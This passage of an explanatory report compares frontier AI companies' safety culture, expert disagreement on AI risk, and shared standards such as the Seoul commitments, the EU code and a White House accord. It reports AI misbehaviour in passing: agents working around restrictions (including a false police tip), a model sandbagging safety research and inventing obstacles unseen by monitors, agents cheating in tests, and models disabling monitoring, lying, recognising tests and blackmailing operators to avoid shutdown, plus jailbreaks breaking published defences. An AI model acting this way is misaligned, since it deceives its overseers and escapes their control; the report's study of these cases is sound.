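Five companies appear in both comparisons. The rank correlation between their index scores and their culture ratings is only 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Most of the mismatch comes from xAI, which ranks second on culture and last of the five on the index. In its framework, xAI promises to protect whistleblowers and mentions surveying employees about important future developments in AI, and Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for both. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card (a document describing a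 model and its test results) that its framework had led people to expect.

Google scored zero for speaking up because its framework does not cover the subject. It still scored 5.6 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy, because the institute also read the company's code of conduct and survey answers. These ratings evidently depend a good deal on which documents the graders read.

The two comparisons agree much more closely on companies' overall scores, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, which produced the framework ratings.

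### What do these scores measure?

These assessments mostly measure visible practices and stated values, the upper layers of Schein's model of culture. Stelling and colleagues say they may underrate companies that don't document everything they do, and overrate companies that don't do everything they document. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture.

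When the institute rated whistleblowing policies, it gave no points where it found no information. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and scored 0, though it may well have a policy. The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest overall scores. This may be because careless companies are less willing to answer questions, or because not answering lowered their scores. Giving no points for missing information can reasonably be defended, because giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward secrecy.

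The index also partly measures belief. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. Another is whether the company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. A company could be very careful about biological weapons and still do badly on both indicators because its leaders find talk of extinction far-fetched.

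Removing the two domains most exposed to this problem, information sharing (which contains those two indicators) and existential safety, barely changes the ranking. Averaging the letter grades for the other four domains gives Anthropic about 2.7, OpenAI 2.2, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.3, Alibaba 0.8, Z.ai 0.6, xAI 0.4, DeepSeek 0.2 and Mistral 0. The order is the same except that Alibaba and Z.ai, which were 0.01 apart, change places. The reviewers' own beliefs could still have influenced every grade.

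### Can staff report bad news?

Comparing whistleblowing terms comes closer to comparing the companies' habits, because these terms affect what happens to an employee who objects. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its staff agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases where both sides sign one.

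Each policy has gaps that the other fills. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days, while Anthropic sets no such deadline. Anthropic lets investigators and an anonymous employee exchange messages, which OpenAI's policy does not provide for. Anthropic's policy also explicitly covers misleading statements to regulators or the public about AI capabilities, a category OpenAI did not select in the survey. None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking how often people who report problems suffer retaliation.

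The companies' records look worse than their policies. Meta's policy scored nearly as well as OpenAI's, but the company obtained an emergency ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir. She faces penalties of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination as its reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether her objection played a part. A former Google DeepMind engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies.

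Hardly any of these disputes concern catastrophic risk. They are still relevant, because an employee deciding whether to report a dangerous model will probably remember what happened to the last person who embarrassed the company. But larger companies will have more disputes because they employ more people, and the institute's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the absence of recorded disputes at companies such as DeepSeek, whose staff may have no complaints or may be afraid to make them.

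The institute suggests a better test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". That statement is essentially one of Zohar's climate questions. The institute's record of the nine companies lists no such survey.

### How fast do companies find and admit problems?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

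The delay suggests that Anthropic was not closely checking what its models did on the live internet. It responded better, publishing an embarrassing account and suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably makes some of its research harder.

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, five weeks after first revealing it. But in survey answers the institute collected before the breach, OpenAI admitted that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also said that outside testers had finished their work on its latest model only after many of its own staff had started using it.

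Legal deadlines do not fully solve this. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mostly requires death or injury, so it probably would not cover a false police tip. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that rarely checks its logs can overlook an incident for months without violating it.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety culture, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. Aviation safety staff often welcome a rise in near-miss reports for this reason. It is more useful to know how long a problem lasted, who noticed it and what changed afterwards.

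OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, is encouraging by that standard. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. Researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, against about 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities research. OpenAI published these results about its own leading model, and admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. A company that punished bad news would have been unlikely to publish such a report, although a single report does not show that OpenAI is consistently candid.

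A model's behaviour does not directly measure its developer's safety culture. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Because the rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, much of the variation must come from how developers trained each model. A company's culture would show in how it responded to such a result, for instance whether managers released a model they knew had cheated in half its runs.

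### Are AI companies getting used to danger?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may be drifting towards disaster even while they follow all their own safety procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, some engineers feared that cold weather would make the seals fail. They had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight and all seven astronauts died.

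Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such failures and see all four in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like delay. Each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve, even though the good result may have been luck. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, so their findings may not reach anyone who can act on them. Companies also largely write and enforce their own rules. Boeing's employees similarly did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

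They admit that "consistency is not proof". They chose three disasters as case studies because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how many organisations under the same pressures avoided disaster. AI companies also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did.

One proposed test of safety culture is what prompts a company to change its safety policy. If the company is learning, the policy should change when it gets new information about risk; if it is normalising deviance, the policy should loosen when competitors advance. The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited both its ambiguous thresholds and its competitors' progress.

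xAI's record looks more like normalisation. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI also changed many statements of what it "would" do into what it "may" do. Google DeepMind similarly loosened its wording, and began to allow itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. An unexplained change could still be a harmless simplification, but staff and outsiders have no way to tell.

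### What would a sound comparison need?

Measuring safety culture well would require access to the companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and read private company records. Since culture changes slowly, they would study it in depth from time to time, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They grade audits by how much the auditors must rely on the company's word. The two strictest grades are not yet feasible, but Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers could soon accept audits more demanding than today's outside tests.

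The auditors could also survey staff at every company and calculate the agreement index for each team. Questions about events would work better than requests for a rating, because Anthropic's staff may hold their employer to a higher standard than Meta's do, and so give it a lower score for the same conduct. The survey could largely avoid this problem by asking whether, in the past six months, a person saw a colleague shorten a safety test to meet a deadline. Comparing Chinese and Western companies would be harder. In 2016, Noort and colleagues compared more than 13,000 air traffic staff in 21 European countries and found that safety culture scores varied with national attitudes to uncertainty, so a gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's scores might partly reflect where their staff grew up.

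Researchers would also need to check survey answers against records, such as how many days it took to fix a fault after an employee first noticed it, or how often a safety objection changed a release. To learn whether the scores predict anything, they would then have to see whether companies that scored well had fewer serious incidents in later years.

Companies could take part without agreeing about extinction. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the usual talk of existential risk from AI as speculative and distracting. But the warning signs they draw from past disasters include constant rush, cultures of "no bad news" and safety rituals that don't reduce risk. These closely resemble the signs that worry Barkett and colleagues. Even a chief executive who dismisses loss of control has good reason to find out whether engineers are hiding faults.

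The bigger obstacle is companies' willingness to take part. A voluntary comparison would probably attract the companies that already answer surveys and miss xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose habits outsiders know least about.

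## Would a shared scientific assessment bring the companies' beliefs closer?

A scientific assessment could bring the companies' beliefs closer if the companies disagree because some don't know the evidence, but it would do much less if they start from different assumptions about how the world works. Two studies have tried to find out which of these explains disagreement among people who think about AI risk, though neither studied the companies' staff.

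### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers.

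The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted them built later or never.

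Many respondents did not know the idea behind that expectation, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. It holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system that schedules meetings and a system that designs drugs would both fail if somebody switched them off, so each has a reason to avoid that, whatever its developers intended. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match the detailed results.)

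People who knew less about AI safety research also tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always switch off a bad AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, a clear report that every company's leaders read might change many minds.

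The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which may explain part of the correlation. Only about one in ten of the people invited to take the survey did so, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that funded it.

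Field also tested the idea more directly by giving each person one of four short passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of them clearly changed people's views. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Few people would change their view of the future after five minutes of reading anyway.

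Another result is more encouraging for a common standard. While 43 per cent of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

### Eight weeks of argument

The second study gave people far more time. It was an adversarial collaboration, a method in which researchers with clashing views work together to design tests of their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023, and the peer-reviewed account is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

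The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not. The worried participants were all specialists in AI or related risks. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

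| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate explained little of even this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain the gap between these 22 people.

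Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

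The groups mostly disagreed about matters that will take longer to settle. They differed on when AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These views rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

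The worried group and the sceptics agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including very low human well-being, the worried group gave a median estimate of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. Many sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One said that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

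The study was small and is now old, and staff of the organisation that funded it helped to choose the worried group. The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI would not have counted.

### Why the same evidence can leave people far apart

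Some failure to converge is reasonable, as the rule for updating a probability shows. If two people agree on how strongly a finding supports the danger, each should calculate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose a worried person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.12 per cent. They then agree that a new finding is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. The worried person should move to 71 per cent and the sceptic to 1.2 per cent. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way. To reach even the worried person's original estimate, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

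Their precautions would still become more alike. In the earlier model of a company choosing safeguards, where each unit halves the risk, the sceptic would want 4 units instead of 0.7, and the worried person would want 10 instead of 8. Companies could therefore gain a good deal from shared evidence even if they never agreed on a probability.

### The assessments that exist

Three international groups now try to supply such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the second in a series that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Britain. In July, a panel that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025 published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Casper and Mindermann led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a narrower document that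 grew out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore in May and sets out what researchers should study.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | About 30 writers under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations | 40 scientists and experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs | A small writing team, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries |
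| How does it handle disagreement? | It describes the rival views | Members broadly agree with the text, but need not endorse every point | It keeps to points of broad agreement, after rounds of comments |
| What part do companies play? | They comment on a draft, and the writers decide what to change | None formally; members serve in a personal capacity | Their staff contribute in a personal capacity |
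| What does it conclude about loss of control? | Current systems cannot cause it; experts disagree widely about future ones | Reliable ways of keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | It gives no estimate, but says early warning signs have appeared |

The February report is the most useful of the three for identifying where the companies disagree. It says that people would lose control of AI only if three conditions were met together: a system is capable of undermining control, it tends to use that capability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Two companies that both say "loss of control is unlikely" may doubt different conditions, in which case different findings would change their minds.

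On the first condition, the report found that in laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it. Models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested. But they could not yet work alone for long periods or complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing a cloud-computing company's identity checks. According to the report, some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

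In 2024, Computer Weekly reported similar disagreement among the experts behind the interim edition. Two years of shared assessment have evidently not ended that disagreement, but they have clarified what the experts disagree about.

The UN panel sounded more worried. It wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is accumulating. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but its executive summary does not mention that experts dispute how likely loss of control is. The United Nations (2026) said the panel's first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

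The three documents are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second and sits on the steering committee of the third, and several writers worked on both the first and the third. Their agreement that loss of control deserves serious study is some evidence that it does, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for confirmation from people outside this group.

The Singapore document's contributors come from the widest range of companies and include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed that researchers urgently need tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear "red lines" for abilities that undermine control, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. No one from xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is listed as a contributor, and none of those companies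 reviewed the February report either.

Agreeing on research is also easier than agreeing on conduct, because a company can support research into red lines without promising to stop if it reaches one. Casper and Mindermann compare cooperation on research to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information, which benefits both with little loss to either.

### When competitors test each other's models

Competitors can also examine the evidence together. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

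OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made up more facts. The Claude models were good at keeping an operator's hidden instructions secret, though somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of its measures, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including for biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

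Each company thus learned about weaknesses in its models from a competitor. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the right balance was probably in between, with OpenAI's models declining more questions and Anthropic's attempting more. The evidence that either company changed its conduct is weaker. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on several of the weaknesses, but it had released that model before the results came out. Competition also limited the trust between the companies. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

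Researchers from competing companies have also written papers together. In July 2025 about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, argued that developers can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and that careless training could make this impossible. They asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning remains and to consider the results before releasing a model. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning this way, but its staff were working on the method before the joint paper, so the paper may not have caused the change.

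That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Anyone with the models could repeat the attacks, so people could accept the result whatever they believed about extinction. But the researchers were volunteers, many of whom already worried about safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their chief executives believe.

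### What an assessment cannot settle

Companies hold much of the best evidence. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly see the test results developers choose to share, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". OpenAI looked for and published evidence that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, which is how outsiders know about the problem. Amodei and Altman have proposed having evaluators work inside the companies, which could make assessments less dependent on what the companies choose to look for and publish.

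Models also change faster than reports. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who led the February report, explains why they began publishing interim updates. The February edition used evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would have become roughly three to eight times longer in the following year. A sceptic who quotes the February judgement that current systems cannot cause loss of control is therefore relying on evidence about much weaker models.

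A consensus can also hide the opinions that matter most. Suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent. A report could truthfully say that nearly all the experts think catastrophe very unlikely, yet the average of their estimates is about 5 per cent. Readers need to see the tenth expert's reasons, because the decision may depend on whether they are sound.

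Experts who know the same things may even give different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. You could reasonably say one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. A sceptic may be answering the first kind of question about AI and a worried person the second. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, since most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance.

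Unlike the Ozone Trends Panel, a panel on catastrophic AI risk has no past losses to measure. It also cannot decide how much evidence a company should want before it accepts a costly delay. That amount depends on whether the company would rather risk taking a needless precaution or missing a necessary one. Lack of knowledge is also only part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

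### What should change people's minds?

People should change their minds when a finding contradicts what they would have predicted. Anyone who thinks of AI as a tool without goals of its own should be troubled that models from competing companies lied, disabled monitoring or attempted blackmail to keep working. Researchers often provoked this behaviour, in one case by telling a model to reach its goal "at all costs", so a sceptic can reasonably discount it somewhat. The July 2026 breach is harder to discount, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes a good test result less reassuring than it was in 2023 and should concern sceptics who trust monitoring.

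Some findings should make a worried person more hopeful. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was among the most capable models and also among the best behaved. This result and Gray Swan's cheating rates suggest that capable models do not automatically misbehave, though good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. The worried participants in 2023 also disagreed with the sceptics about how well society would respond. Since then, OpenAI has stopped training after a breach, and both Chinese and American leaders have said that people must keep control of AI. These responses may be inadequate, but someone who expected almost no response should lower their estimate of the risk a little.

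Sceptics and worried people would learn more from tests if they agreed in advance what the results would mean. The question about METR was an attempt at this, but its wording left room for dispute about what counts as avoiding shutdown. It might be enough for an AI to rent computers from several cloud companies so that its copies could restart one another, or the AI might have to break into secure data centres, which is far harder. The two sides would need to choose between these standards before they saw the result.

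## Which common standards have the companies accepted, and where did agreement fail?

People can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. In a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In one of his examples, some people favour protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because losing species could destabilise ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. They can all support the same law even though they might never agree on the reasons for it.

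Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Researchers tended to divide into those who worried about AI's present harms, such as biased software, and those who worried about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could keep their own views and still cooperate on selected policies that served both. AI companies might do the same. For example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta could want a model tested because customers dislike unreliable agents, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic could want it tested because he fears losing control of such agents.

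The objection is that such an agreement may fail when a hard case forces people to give their reasons. For example, supporters of the species law no longer agree if a dam would wipe out a small fish with no known use to medicine or its ecosystem. A hard case for AI companies would be a profitable model that passes every misuse test and pleases customers, but occasionally seems to hide what it is doing.

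### The Seoul commitments and the European code

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

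On paper, this was a rule for stopping, and both Meta and Anthropic accepted it. They could because each company chose its own thresholds, and a company that thought loss of control far-fetched could leave that risk out, as Meta did. Eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had no framework in METR's comparison ten months after the deadline. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

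The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. They must also report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. But each company proposes how much risk it will accept, and the EU's AI Office can question that proposal.

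| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code's safety chapter, August 2025 | Public reason for its position on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Broadly supportive |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Feared that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, but signed anyway |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Broadly supportive |
| xAI | Signed | Signed this chapter only | Said other parts harmed innovation and went too far on copyright |
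| Meta | Signed | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not on the list | None known |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Did not sign | Not on the list | None known |

Mistral is the clearest example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does not believe in AGI, and a week before the code came out he had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Mistral nevertheless signed a chapter that requires it to assess loss of control. It had a practical reason to sign, since doing so made it easier to comply with a law that would apply anyway.

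Meta's refusal to sign the code fits its leaders' scepticism about catastrophe, but the company gave legal reasons, and a company could share Anthropic's fears and still think the code badly drafted. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is consistent with Elon Musk's warnings, although few reviewers have thought well of its conduct since then.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 brought together people who disagree even more. Basu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord also covers protections against models getting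 into systems they should not, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who says no new laws are needed, signed the same document as Amodei, who wants a federal agency. Its mention of future "laws or regulations" is vague enough to suit both. The signatories also did not have to agree on its purpose. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

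The accord is easy to sign partly because it demands so little. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports on an AI conference held days later, where speakers seemed to think that nothing proposed so far, including the accord, was enough. The conference's rules kept Newton from naming the speakers, but the guests included executives from the leading developers.

### Three proposed regulators

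By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each described the kind of regulator they wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found a good deal of overlap. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a body that can limit access to a model it considers too dangerous. They also want the United States to set the terms, and cite the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They differ over who should make the final decision.

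| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body it resembles | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would run it? | The US government | The industry would pay, under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| What makes a model safe enough? | The agency finds no reason to block it | It does well in reviews, which are voluntary at first | Its developer meets standards that the forum certifies |
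| What happens otherwise? | The agency can block its release from the first day | Perhaps nothing at first; later it might lose access to the market | The company or country loses access to frontier models and markets |
| What the design seems to assume about the risk | A dangerous model could come soon, and its developer might release it anyway | There is time to begin with voluntary reviews | The danger crosses borders, and others need American technology enough to comply |

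The last row is only an inference from the designs, since people can support a regulator for other reasons. Hassabis may have chosen a voluntary start because he thought Congress would accept nothing stronger. Still, whether each body would work depends partly on these assumptions. Altman's forum depends on other countries wanting access to American models, and the threat to withhold access is weaker when anyone can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

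None of these designs, as Axios describes them, sets in advance how much risk is acceptable. The examiners would largely decide what counts as safe enough. This helps the three men agree that a regulator should exist, but leaves its staff to settle the hardest argument.

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Competitors may have found it the easiest to endorse because it requires the least of them at first. Critics fear that all three plans would shut out start-ups and open-source developers.

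### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's idea of putting outside evaluators inside the companies has made faster progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted it. Huamani reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations. They would check its safety practices, report incidents, and track how much of the research AI is doing, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

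Zuckerberg also supports outside evaluation, but for a different purpose. At the White House, he said the accord's layers of auditing were a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. This fits his view that each company should look after its own models. Amodei also wants evaluators to help companies keep to a shared pace. Anthropic's evaluators would collect the numbers needed for an agreement on pace, whereas an audit of Meta against its own rules would mainly show whether Meta had followed them.

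METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this access can be. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

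That worry is reasonable, but it complicates a common standard, because the information competitors would need to check whether Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace is often information that would help them catch up. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing only shortened versions. They also want a nonprofit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Even with these safeguards, competitors would have to trust the auditors' conclusions without seeing the full reports.

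### A limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule that might require companies to stop making their models more capable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for a shared measure of model capability and published OpenAI's scores, although they help its competitors. He suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross the first until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone for that progress could be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

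Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to guess the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of writing. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, they give the model text it has not seen, and record the chance it assigned to each token that came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(chance given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

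Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in four predictions. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39)/4 = 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8. This means its average loss is the same as that of a random guess among about 2.8 equally likely options. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

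The scores OpenAI published are losses, also called log-perplexity. They come from predicting computer code kept out of training (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

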